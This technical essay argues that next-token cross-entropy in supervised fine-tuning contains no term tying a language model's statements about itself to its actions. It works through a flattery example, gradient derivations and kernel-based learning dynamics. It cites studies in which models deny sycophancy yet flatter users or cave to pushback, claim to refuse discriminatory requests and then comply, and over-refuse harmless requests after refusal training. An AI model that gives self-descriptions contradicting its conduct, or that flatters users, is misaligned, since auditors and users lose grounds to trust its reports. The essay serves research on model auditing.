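# Why next-token cross-entropy contains no term tying a model's self-descriptions to its actions

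## What supervised fine-tuning computes, and what counts as consistency

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on prompts paired with target responses. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers requests, and the pairs they choose can shape both what the assistant does and how it describes itself. For example, one pair might train the model to criticise a weak poem, and another might train it to answer "No" when a user asks whether it flatters people. Whether training on the second pair affects how the model responds to poems depends on what SFT computes. This matters to people who audit models, because they would like to treat a model's account of itself as evidence of how it will behave.

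A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the preceding tokens and on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

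Pretraining, the first phase, uses a very large body of text. The target at each position is the next token in that text, so nobody has to label anything. In an example from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, a chunk of five tokens supplies four targets: the second token given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions. According to the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in the RLHF Book, an online textbook, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, where a fine-tuned model would reply that the capital is Paris. The difference is one of degree. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if its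 input is written as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, since a helpful reply is then a likely continuation.

SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining but on different data. The RLHF Book puts the usual learning rate for SFT one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and a reward scores them.

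### The loss for one response

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the target response. The probability that the model gives to the whole response is a product with one factor per token, where the upright bar means "given":

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes a high probability into a low penalty. The result is the cross-entropy loss for that response:

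L(x, y) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The recipe has been stable. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction-tuning datasets, and *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on Bangla mathematics problems, both minimise this quantity over the response tokens.

With the natural logarithm, a target token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds −log 0.9 = 0.105 to the loss. A target token at probability 0.1 adds 2.303, about twenty-two times as much, and one at 0.01 adds 4.605. Suppose the target response is the word "No" followed by the token that marks the end of a reply, and the model gives these two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 2.303 + 0.105 = 2.408, which equals −log 0.09, where 0.09 is the joint probability of the two tokens. Training then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which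 the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If repeated steps raise the probability of "No" to 0.9 and the end token stays at 0.9, the loss falls to 0.211.

Each term in the loss uses the preceding tokens from the target, a method called teacher forcing. If a target critique begins "The second stanza drags", the term for "drags" depends on the probability the model gives that word after "The second stanza", even if the model would have opened with a compliment. Because the whole target is known in advance, the model scores every position in a single pass without generating a reply, and a mask hides later tokens from earlier positions.

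The loss usually excludes prompt tokens as targets, though they still affect the probability of every response token. Sebastian Raschka explains this practice with an example of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. If every token counted, about 95% of the terms would train the model to reproduce the user's text. However, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that for models fine-tuned on data with short responses, small prompt-token weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt and response tokens; the conventional loss is the special case with weights of 0 and 1, respectively. Under the conventional loss, a question-and-answer pair about flattery trains the model to predict only the answer.

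Trainers sum these losses over the dataset or average them over all response tokens. Either way, longer responses contribute more terms. A two-token "No" contributes two terms and a 200-token critique contributes 200, so critiques can account for almost all of the terms even when the dataset has equal numbers of each kind of pair.

### Two prompts about flattery

A self-description example is a training pair whose target response describes what the model values, is like or would do. For example, the prompt is "Do you flatter users?" and the target is "No". A behavioural demonstration is a pair whose target response carries out, refuses or otherwise acts on a request. For example, the prompt contains a weak poem and asks for an opinion, and the target is either praise or criticism. The data format lets the developer choose either target for the poem, so a dataset can include praise for it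 and still include "No" as the answer to the question about flattery.

Real datasets can contain both kinds of pair on the same subject. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025), a LessWrong post, contrasts two pairs about murder. In the first, a user asks for help murdering his boss and the assistant refuses. In the second, a user asks whether murder is always wrong and the assistant says that it is. Both targets express disapproval of murder, but only the refusal responds to a request for help committing one.

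Companies have also had to deal with flattery. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back its model GPT-4o after users grew frustrated with its excessive agreement, a case cited in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent. A model can also deny a related habit, giving in to pushback, and still do it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, pushed back when it was right, and counted how often it abandoned the correct answer. They also asked the model to predict that rate. It predicted 0% for every subject, although the measured rates varied by subject.

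### Consistency as prediction

Consistency is the degree to which a model's self-description correctly predicts what it does on the prompts the description covers. The answer "No" to the question about flattery is consistent if the model goes on to criticise weak poems, and inconsistent if it praises them. Consistency is a relation between the trained model's outputs. It is separate from agreement among the targets in the training data, though that agreement, or the lack of it, can affect whether the outputs are consistent.

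*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind. It pairs a question about a class of requests with a concrete request from that class and tests whether the model's answer predicts its response. The model produces each output without seeing the other. This separation matters because if the poem arrived in the same conversation just after the denial, the "No" would be part of the prompt, and the model could fit its critique to it. An auditor who asks a model about itself wants to know what it will do later in conversations with other users, which won't include the interview.

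Software samples each token from the model's probabilities, so the model may criticise a poem on one run and praise it on the next. Its behaviour is therefore a rate, and a description of that rate can be accurate in more than one way. Blandfort and Pawar score predictions on how close they are to the measured rates and on whether they correctly rank situations by how often the behaviour occurs. If a model says it never flatters users but flatters one in fifty, its answer is close to the overall rate but doesn't help predict which user it will flatter.

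A description can also be too vague to predict anything. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early study of whether explanations let people predict a model's answers on new inputs, has a separate category for inputs on which the reader can infer nothing. In the poem example, "I try to be supportive" would belong in that category, since a supportive reader might praise the poem or point out its faults. No behaviour contradicts such a description, but that doesn't count in its favour. In other cases, a reader could have guessed the behaviour without any description, from general knowledge of AI assistants. The description is still consistent, but it is weak evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ask the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compare the answers.

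Consistency in this sense does not require a true report of what goes on inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training included that statement. It need not have inspected its own architecture. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) draws the same distinction for reports about decisions. An accurate report may come from a stored fact about the model's preferences rather than from monitoring the process that produces a choice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's decision process. If a model learned from one set of pairs to answer "No" when asked whether it flatters,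 and from another set to give criticism, its answer would correctly predict its behavior even though no internal check connects the two.

Consistency does not require good behaviour either. A model that answers "Yes, I flatter users" and then praises every weak poem is as consistent as one that denies flattering users and criticises weak poems. *Self-CTRL*, by Pres and colleagues, gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This rule is poor, but an auditor with an accurate description of it could see where the model refuses too much and where too little. A model that says it refuses every request, and does, is also consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes training methods that push a model towards similar outputs on related inputs without labelled target outputs. Bad outputs can meet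 that goal if they agree with each other. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues grant that consistency between behaviour and explanation does not by itself guarantee honesty.

There are three views on whether SFT produces consistency, and all of them are compatible with the formula for the loss. The first is that any consistency must come from the data, the network or an added objective, because the loss adds up separate penalties and never compares the answer about flattery with the treatment of the poem. Pres and colleagues write in *Self-CTRL* that a model can therefore learn plausible answers about itself without learning to make them predictive. The second view is that the same parameters produce both outputs, so a training step on one will generally change the other. Pres and colleagues cautiously accept a version of this in *Position*, writing that consistent prediction "may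 emerge" at scale if the process behind the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases. The third view is that the coupling comes from the pretraining data, which are full of people and characters whose statements and actions tend to agree. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate such characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant, so training on what the assistant says can also change what it does.

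## The argument that the loss has no consistency term

The view that consistency must come from somewhere other than the loss rests on the loss's form. The SFT loss is a sum over examples and token positions, and each term depends on a single prompt, its target up to that position and the model's parameters. Consistency depends on two outputs, the model's answer about itself and its response to a request. No term takes both outputs as arguments, so no term measures whether they agree. The loss contains none of the model's own responses, only the probabilities the model gives to targets somebody else chose.

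The flattery example makes this easy to check. Treat each response as a choice between two options and ignore the token that ends the reply. The model answers "No" or "Yes" to "Do you flatter users?", and it criticises or praises the weak poem. Write s for the probability of "No" and c for the probability of criticism. If the targets are "No" and criticism, the loss is

L = −log s − log c

If the targets are "No" and praise, it is

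L = −log s − log (1 − c)

Either way, one term contains s and the other contains c.

### The gradient at the poem

Training acts on these probabilities through numbers called logits. At each position the network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

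If the target is option t, the loss is therefore

−log pₜ = −zₜ + log (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The derivative of the second part with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ. The first part contributes −1 at the correct option's logit and nothing at the others, so the gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus the target value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. *DyKAF* (2025), a paper on rescaling gradients during training, derives this for a single softmax layer. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use the same expression at every position of an SFT target and call it the prediction error.

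Suppose the model gives praise 0.9 and criticism 0.1, and the target is criticism. The gradient is 0.9 at the logit for praise and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 at the logit for criticism. Training changes parameters and not logits directly, but this gradient is the signal that passes back into the network, and it favours lowering the first logit and raising the second. Neither number depends on s. They are the same for a model that denies flattering users with probability 0.99 and for one that denies it with probability 0.01. A small change in the logits for the flattery question therefore leaves the gradient at the poem's logits where it was. In symbols,

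∂²L / ∂z(question) ∂z(poem) = 0

To say that the loss has no consistency term means exactly that this mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. The loss then splits into a part that depends only on the question's logits and a part that depends only on the poem's. A loss that tied the two outputs to each other would have a non-zero mixed derivative somewhere.

### Equal losses and unequal agreement

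Suppose a model is trained on two targets, "No" and praise, and gives each a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0.211. A second model, trained on "No" and criticism, also gives each of its targets 0.9, so its loss is the same. Yet an auditor who could rely on the second model's denial would be misled by the first's.

One way to put a number on the difference is the expected agreement. Draw an answer to the question and, separately, a response to the poem, and count the pair as a match if it is "No" with criticism or "Yes" with praise. The probability of a match is

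agreement = s × c + (1 − s) × (1 − c)

This is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the model that praises and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the model that criticises.

Each product in this formula multiplies a probability from one prompt by a probability from the other, so the effect of raising c depends on s. As c rises, agreement changes at the rate 2s − 1, which is 0.8 when s is 0.9 and −0.8 when s is 0.1. Training that maximised agreement would therefore push a model that denies flattery towards criticism and one that admits it towards praise. Under the SFT loss, the direction in which training pushes the response to the poem depends only on the target for the poem.

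The SFT loss also starts from a product, s × c, which is the probability that both targets appear. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss splits into one term for s and one for c. The logarithm of the agreement does not split this way, because the agreement is a sum of two products.

The two models have equal losses only because they have different datasets. On a single dataset with the targets "No" and criticism, the model that praises has a loss of 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.408, far above 0.211, so SFT can remove the inconsistency. However, the penalty of 2.303 comes from the mismatch between the model's praise and the target for the poem. If the developer changed the other target from "No" to "Yes", so that praise agreed with the self-description in the data, the penalty for praise would still be 2.303.

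When the data contain only self-description examples, the loss is −log s, which is 0.105 at s = 0.9 whether the model criticises every poem, praises every poem or chooses between the two at random. The gradient at the poem's logits is exactly zero. A developer could write thousands of statements about the assistant's honesty, and the loss would still be the same for an honest critic and a flatterer that describe themselves identically. A training step on those statements also changes parameters that the model uses for poems, so its reviews may change, but the formula for the loss does not determine how.

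### What a perfect fit would do

A network flexible enough to assign any probabilities would reach the lowest possible loss by matching the distribution of targets for each prompt in the dataset. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, gives the standard account. The summed loss is, up to scale, an average over the empirical distribution, which weights every example in the dataset equally, and minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. If the same prompt occurs with several different targets, the average loss on that prompt equals the entropy of the targets plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the targets' distribution and the model's. The entropy does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal.

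The ideal minimiser reproduces the distribution in the data. Suppose the weak poem occurs 100 times, with criticism as the target in 70 cases and praise in 30. A model that criticises with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, and one that criticises with probability 0.9 has 0.765. The extra 0.154 is the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the second model's. If the target for the flattery question is always "No", the ideal minimiser will deny that it flatters anyone but praise the weak poem 30% of the time. More training or a bigger network would not remove this inconsistency, since the model already fits the data perfectly.

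Consistency can still come from the data. If the people who wrote the examples matched the self-descriptions to the demonstrations, a model that fit the data perfectly would be consistent on those prompts. If they later replaced the demonstrations but not the descriptions, a model that fit the new dataset perfectly would reproduce the mismatch.

The loss does not constrain what an ideal minimiser does on prompts outside the dataset. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this point about language models in general in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, and they illustrate it with a very small artificial language. Its strings, such as aabb, follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training distribution. Whatever a model writes after it has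 no effect on the loss, but one can still check whether the completed string obeys the first rule.

An ordinary transformer, trained only to predict these strings, obeyed the rule on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 random seeds. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, each with an extra loss term on additional data, which was helpful for one model and poisoned for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss on the original language, but they obeyed the rule at widely different rates. In the flattery case, a dataset might cover the question and a range of poems but no business plans. A model could then deny flattery, criticise every weak poem, praise every business plan, and still reach the lowest possible loss.

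A real dataset with broad coverage gives few prompts a probability of exactly zero, but Reizinger and colleagues extend the point to prompts that are merely very rare. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, under a simplified mathematical model of pretraining text. They prove that for a distribution with this ability there is another, arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence, that lacks the ability on long enough prompts. This is possible because rare prompts carry almost no weight in an average. Suppose the flattery question makes up one example in a million. If a model's probability of "No" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its loss on that example rises by 2.197, but its average loss rises by only about 0.000002, which is too little to notice on the training curve even though the model has reversed its claim about itself.

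### What the terms have in common

In *Position*, Pres and colleagues write that current objectives mostly optimise a model's behaviour on each input "independently". That is accurate for the terms of the loss but misleading for the network, because the same parameters produce every probability in the sum and their gradient adds up contributions from all the examples. The equations of Huang and colleagues include this interaction as a gradient kernel, which measures how far a training step on one prompt moves the model's output on another. The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise separates a similarity term, which covers a pair of inputs, from an updating term.

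The second derivative with respect to the parameters can therefore be non-zero for parameters that serve both prompts, even though the mixed derivative with respect to the logits is zero. *DyKAF* derives the matrix of second derivatives over the whole dataset for a model with a single weight matrix. Although every example uses the same weights, this matrix is a sum with one term per example. Each term contains that example's input and the model's predictions on it, and no term multiplies the prediction on one example by the prediction on another.

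Some training objectives include terms that take no prompts or responses as input. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large parameters, including those that produce the model's self-descriptions and actions. Two models with parameters of the same overall size receive the same penalty, even if one acts as it claims to and the other does the opposite. Weight decay might still favour a compact solution in which the network reuses one mechanism for both outputs, but the resulting consistency would be a side effect of penalising large parameters.

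There is one important exception, in which an ordinary next-token loss does relate a description to an action. It arises when both are in the same training sequence. Suppose a target response begins "I'm a blunt critic" and goes on to review the poem. The loss for this response is

−log p(description | prompt) − log p(review | prompt, description)

The second term depends on the description because the description is part of the text that precedes the review. Suppose that half the responses in a dataset begin "I'm a blunt critic" and half begin "I'm a gentle critic", and that half the reviews are harsh and half are kind. On the choice between harsh and kind, a model that ignores the opening has a loss of at least 0.693. If blunt critics are always harsh and gentle ones always kind, a model that uses the opening can reduce this loss to zero. If the opening predicts the review 90% of the time,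 the lowest achievable loss is 0.325, and if it predicts the review no better than chance, using it doesn't lower the loss. Acting in line with the description therefore lowers the loss to the extent that descriptions in the data predict actions.

Even here, the gradient at each logit is the prediction minus the target, and the description comes from the dataset, not the model. The model learns how reviews depend on the words before them. That helps if a model describes itself and then acts within one conversation, but it doesn't necessarily help when the poem comes without a description before it. It also doesn't help if every response in the dataset begins "I never flatter", because the model then can't use those words to predict whether a review will be harsh or kind.

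### The same problem in reinforcement learning

In *Position*, Pres and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning does not supply the missing consistency term. Training maximises the expected reward summed over prompts. The reward function takes one prompt and one response, so they call the objective pointwise, like that of SFT. Suppose the reward is 1 for answering "No" to one prompt and 1 for giving praise in response to another. A model that produces each with probability 0.9 has a total expected reward of 1.8. If the second reward is instead for criticism, a model that answers "No" and criticises with the same probabilities also earns 1.8.

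Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, scores the model's own responses, so it can penalise flattery that never occurs in a demonstration. The reward function could also compare a description with an action if both occurred in one conversation and the function scored the whole conversation. If they occur in separate conversations, somebody has to design a reward that takes both responses as input, which is the kind of objective Pres and colleagues propose.

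Their main example of what single scores miss is sycophancy. A single warm review of a poem is not evidence of flattery, because the reviewer may simply like the poem. But if the model is warm when the user claims to have written the poem and cool when the user says a stranger wrote it, the claim of authorship has influenced the review. Each review may look reasonable by itself, so the problem appears only when the two are compared. They diagnose other failures the same way, including models that give different answers to paraphrases of a question and models that learn a new fact without revising what it contradicts.

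A developer could in principle fix all of these with pointwise training, by deciding what the poem deserves and using that verdict as the target in both versions. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is usually much easier than writing the correct response. I think the difficulty is more fundamental for self-descriptions.

The correct answer to "Do you flatter users?" depends on what the particular model does. Nobody can write that answer into the dataset without first measuring the model's behavior, and the measurement can go out of date as training continues.

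Pres and colleagues accept that pointwise objectives may produce consistency at scale, given regular data, an expressive model and broad coverage. They emphasize coverage most. Developers may be close to exhausting the data they can easily obtain, and sycophancy and factual inconsistency are still common. They also acknowledge that building structure into models by hand has often achieved little compared with scaling up general architectures, which is a reason to take the possibility of emergence seriously.

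Their point about data applies less to self-descriptions than to facts about the world, because developers can supplement internet text by writing or generating examples in which an assistant describes itself. Regularity may be harder to achieve. Public text about AI assistants comes from many authors and covers many systems, and a statement that is true of one assistant can be false of another.

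In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues go further and state that self-consistency does not generally emerge from standard training. They illustrate this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. When asked how it handled requests that encourage discrimination, the model replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke or exemplify discrimination. It then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. The example shows that this failure happens, but how often it happens has to be measured and cannot be derived from the form of the loss.

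### Whether the argument proves too much

No common training loss has a term for doing well on new inputs, either. An image classifier's loss adds up penalties on the training images only, yet trained classifiers often label new images correctly. If a model could only have properties that had a term in its loss, neural networks could not generalise. They do generalise, so according to this objection the reasoning must be faulty.

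The objection defeats the version of the argument that treats the missing term as a prediction that descriptions and behaviour will diverge. It does not defeat the weaker version, which says only that a low loss does not guarantee that they agree. Reizinger and colleagues make the weaker claim about abilities in general. Their ordinary transformer obeyed the rule about matching numbers more often than chance, although obeying it made no difference to the loss. They attribute the result to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training procedure to arrive at some solutions and not others when the loss allows several. Such biases do not always make up for a missing term. Pres and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", the finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". No term in the loss links the two directions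 of a statement.

The objection also leaves out a difference between generalisation and consistency. A developer can test whether a classifier generalises by holding back some labelled images and computing the same loss on them. Held-out loss doesn't test consistency in the same way. If the held-back examples resemble the training examples, the target for a new question about flattery is again "No" and the target for a new weak poem may again be praise. A model that fits both has an excellent held-out loss and an agreement near zero. The developer has to measure consistency separately, by comparing the model's answers with its reviews.

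*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the missing term matters. The researchers trained models to explain how their own answers depend on part of a prompt. In one task, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, and the model has to state whether its answer would change without the hint. The researchers recorded the original model's answers with and without the hint and wrote the target explanations from those records. They then minimised the sum of the cross-entropy on the explanations and a KL penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Neither term compares the model's current explanations with its current behaviour.

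Because the penalty only limits change, the trained model's behaviour still drifted on held-out questions. Where it differed from the behaviour of the original model, which supplied the targets, the trained model's explanations more often matched its own new behaviour. They did so 79% of the time in the task with hints, 82% in a task about judging who is at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% in a task about refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The analysis of the ideal minimiser gives no reason to expect it, since the targets described the old behaviour throughout.

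When Guo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained on the explanations alone, the result reversed. Behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Both objectives lack a consistency term, but only one led to coupling, so the absence of that term cannot determine whether coupling occurs. They hypothesise that coupling requires the targets to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. A small penalty was enough, with coupling visible once its weight reached about 0.005. However, they report that an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against the hypothesis, so other factors may be involved.

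These explanations are also an easier case than the question about flattery. The prompt for an explanation contains the question the model would otherwise be answering, so the two outputs start from much of the same text, whereas "Do you flatter users?" does not include a poem for the model to respond to. In the task with hints, Guo and colleagues tested whether this shared text led to shared processing by copying internal activations from one prompt into another and recording how the outputs changed. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

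## The reply from shared parameters

Guo and colleagues measured a coupling between explanations and behaviour, although the loss had no term to produce it, so something other than the loss must have linked the two. The obvious candidate is the network's shared parameters, since the parameters that training changes to raise the probability of "No" also produce the next review of the weak poem.

In its weakest form, this reply is true of almost any network but implies very little. A training step on one prompt has a first-order effect on another unless the relevant gradients are exactly perpendicular, which would be a coincidence. But in a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. With a billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.00003 in magnitude. Sharing parameters therefore makes some effect likely,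 but the effect could be negligible, and it could just as well favour praise as criticism.

The strong form adds a claim about what the model learned in pretraining. A model trained on millions of reviews, apologies and arguments about honesty presumably represents flattery somehow, and separate representations for questions about flattery and acts of flattery would be redundant. If both prompts use the same internal features, a training step that raises the probability of "No" also changes how those features affect reviews. The activation-copying experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests this kind of sharing when two prompts have most of their text in common. Another argument is that consistency is simpler, since a model that denies flattery and avoids it can follow one rule, while a model that denies it but still flatters needs an exception. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*,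 networks tend to learn simple, structured patterns more easily than complicated ones.

### How a step on one prompt reaches another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what one gradient step on a training example does to the model's prediction on a different prompt. For plain gradient descent with a small step size η, the change in the log-probabilities at the other prompt is approximately

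Δ log p(other) ≈ −η × A(other) × K(other, trained) × G(trained)

G is the training error, the prediction minus the target, and it sets the strength and direction of the update. If the model already gives "No" a probability of 0.99, the update is one-ninetieth as strong as it would be at 0.1. Adding denials of flattery to the training data of a model that already denies it will therefore change the model's reviews very little, however much the two prompts overlap.

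K is the gradient kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each logit has a gradient, a list of how fast that logit changes with each parameter. One entry of K is the sum of the products of matching numbers in two of these lists, such as the list for "No" at the flattery question and the list for criticism at the poem. If this entry is positive, raising the logit for "No" also raises the logit for criticism. If it is zero, the logit for criticism doesn't change, and if it is negative, the logit for criticism falls.

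A uses the model's current prediction at the other prompt to convert changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Raising the logits for criticism and praise equally leaves the balance between them unchanged, so A subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. The same change in logits also has less effect on the probability of criticism when the model already strongly favors praise. Raising the logit for criticism by 0.4 relative to praise takes the probability of criticism from 0.5 to 0.60, but from 0.01 to only 0.015.

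For longer responses, Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and the preceding target tokens together as the input and sum the contributions from every target token. The kernel therefore depends on the wording of the responses as well as the prompts.

They illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes the output for images of a 0. Coupling carries the trained output over to similar inputs even where it is wrong. By analogy, the simplest spillover from training on "No" would be for the review of the poem to begin with "No" too. Consistency needs a more specific link in the kernel, between "No" at one prompt and quite different words at the other.

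### What researchers have measured in language models

The formula describes a single training step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. To apply it to a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. This is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* shows that in the digit network, the kernel's size changes a good deal, but the ranking of which digits most affect which others stays mostly the same after an unstable early period. Huang and colleagues adopt the assumption for language models but note that the evidence for it comes from full-parameter SFT of base models over limited training runs. Over longer runs, the higher-order terms the formula omits can matter.

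Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied a stricter test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, which examined whether fine-tuning behaves as though the gradients at the start of training stay fixed throughout. They used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in masked words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently passed and five consistently failed. The passing threshold was fairly low, since a linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and they say they set the thresholds by hand. They suggest that the approximation works when the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining. One of the tasks that failed was sorting questions by type, where the prompt added only a colon.

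Later work on language models is more favourable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the kernel as constant and uses its properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices perform. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that fine-tuning changes the kernel's size but barely changes its direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernel before and during fine-tuning.

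Even with a similarity that high, the overlap between the two prompts can change sign. Suppose the flattery question and the poem each have an overlap of 1 with themselves and 0.05 with each other. If fine-tuning changed the 0.05 to −0.05, a step towards "No" would promote praise instead of criticism. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels would be 0.995, because each prompt's overlap with itself dominates the calculation.

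Refusal training provides direct evidence that overlap causes spillover. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest more than 75%. They also began to refuse over 20% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions about how to kill a Python process. During training, Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel on 25 prompts of each kind, for the first token of the response only. The overlap between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful was high from the start and stayed roughly stable.

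They then reduced the overlap by adding a stage before the refusal training that pushed the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. The refusals then spread less to harmless requests. One of the five over-refusal benchmarks also supplied the harmless prompts for the added stage, so the other four give the cleaner test. Still, this is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the overlap directly and the spillover fell.

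The comparison with self-descriptions is imperfect, though, because Lu and colleagues report the kernel's overall size, which has no sign. The direction of the effect is still clear in their experiment, since a refusal is the same response to either kind of request. But a large kernel between the flattery question and the poem would show only that training on "No" affects the reviews, not whether it makes them harsher or kinder.

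Accumulated effects can also reverse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* follows language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters through SFT, tracking the probability of the target response and of various alternatives. The target kept gaining probability, while rephrased versions of it gained at first and then declined. The thesis attributes the decline to competition, since the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to 1. Once the model has nearly learned the target, the error that was raising the probability of similar responses becomes too small to offset what they lose through this competition. A review of the poem doesn't compete with an answer to the flattery question in this way, but the result shows that an effect seen in the first steps of training may not last to the end.

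If influence ran equally in both directions, training on descriptions would move behaviour as much as training on behaviour moves descriptions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, say that it does, in the sense that a small step to raise the likelihood of one example changes the likelihood of a second as much as the same size of step on the second would change the first. This follows from the formula for plain gradient descent, which multiplies the two examples' gradients together, so their order makes no difference.

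However, developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, Adam's steps depend roughly on the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes, so the symmetry can fail. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the logit for "No" has the gradient (3, 1) while the logit for criticism has (1, −1). Under plain gradient descent, the overlap is 3 − 1 = 2 in both directions. If only the signs count, training the description with a step towards "No" moves both parameters up by the same amount. This leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the logit for criticism changes by 1 − 1 = 0. Training the behaviour with a step towards criticism moves the first parameter up and the second down, which changes the description, because the logit for "No" changes by 3 − 1 = 2.

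### A model with two features

A logistic model with two weights is simple enough to show how overlap affects a whole training run. The flattery question has the features (1, 0), and the weak poem has the features (c, √(1 − c²)), so both have length 1 and their overlap is c. The model's score for a prompt is the sum of each feature times its weight. The logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−score)) converts that score into the probability of answering "No" to the question or of criticizing the poem. For this model, the gradient kernel between the two prompts is c.

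The weights start at zero, so both probabilities are 0.5. Training then takes one step of size 1 on the description alone, with "No" as the target. The error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the weights become (0.5, 0) and the probability of "No" rises to 0.62. The score for the poem is now 0.5 × c. The probability of criticism rises to 0.60 if c = 0.8, stays at 0.5 if c = 0, and falls to 0.40 if c = −0.8. In the last case, training the model to deny flattery makes it more likely to flatter.

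The three-factor formula predicts a rise of 0.20 in the log-probability of criticism for c = 0.8, and the actual rise is 0.18. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction is 0.0200 and the actual rise is 0.0198. As expected, the approximation is good for small steps.

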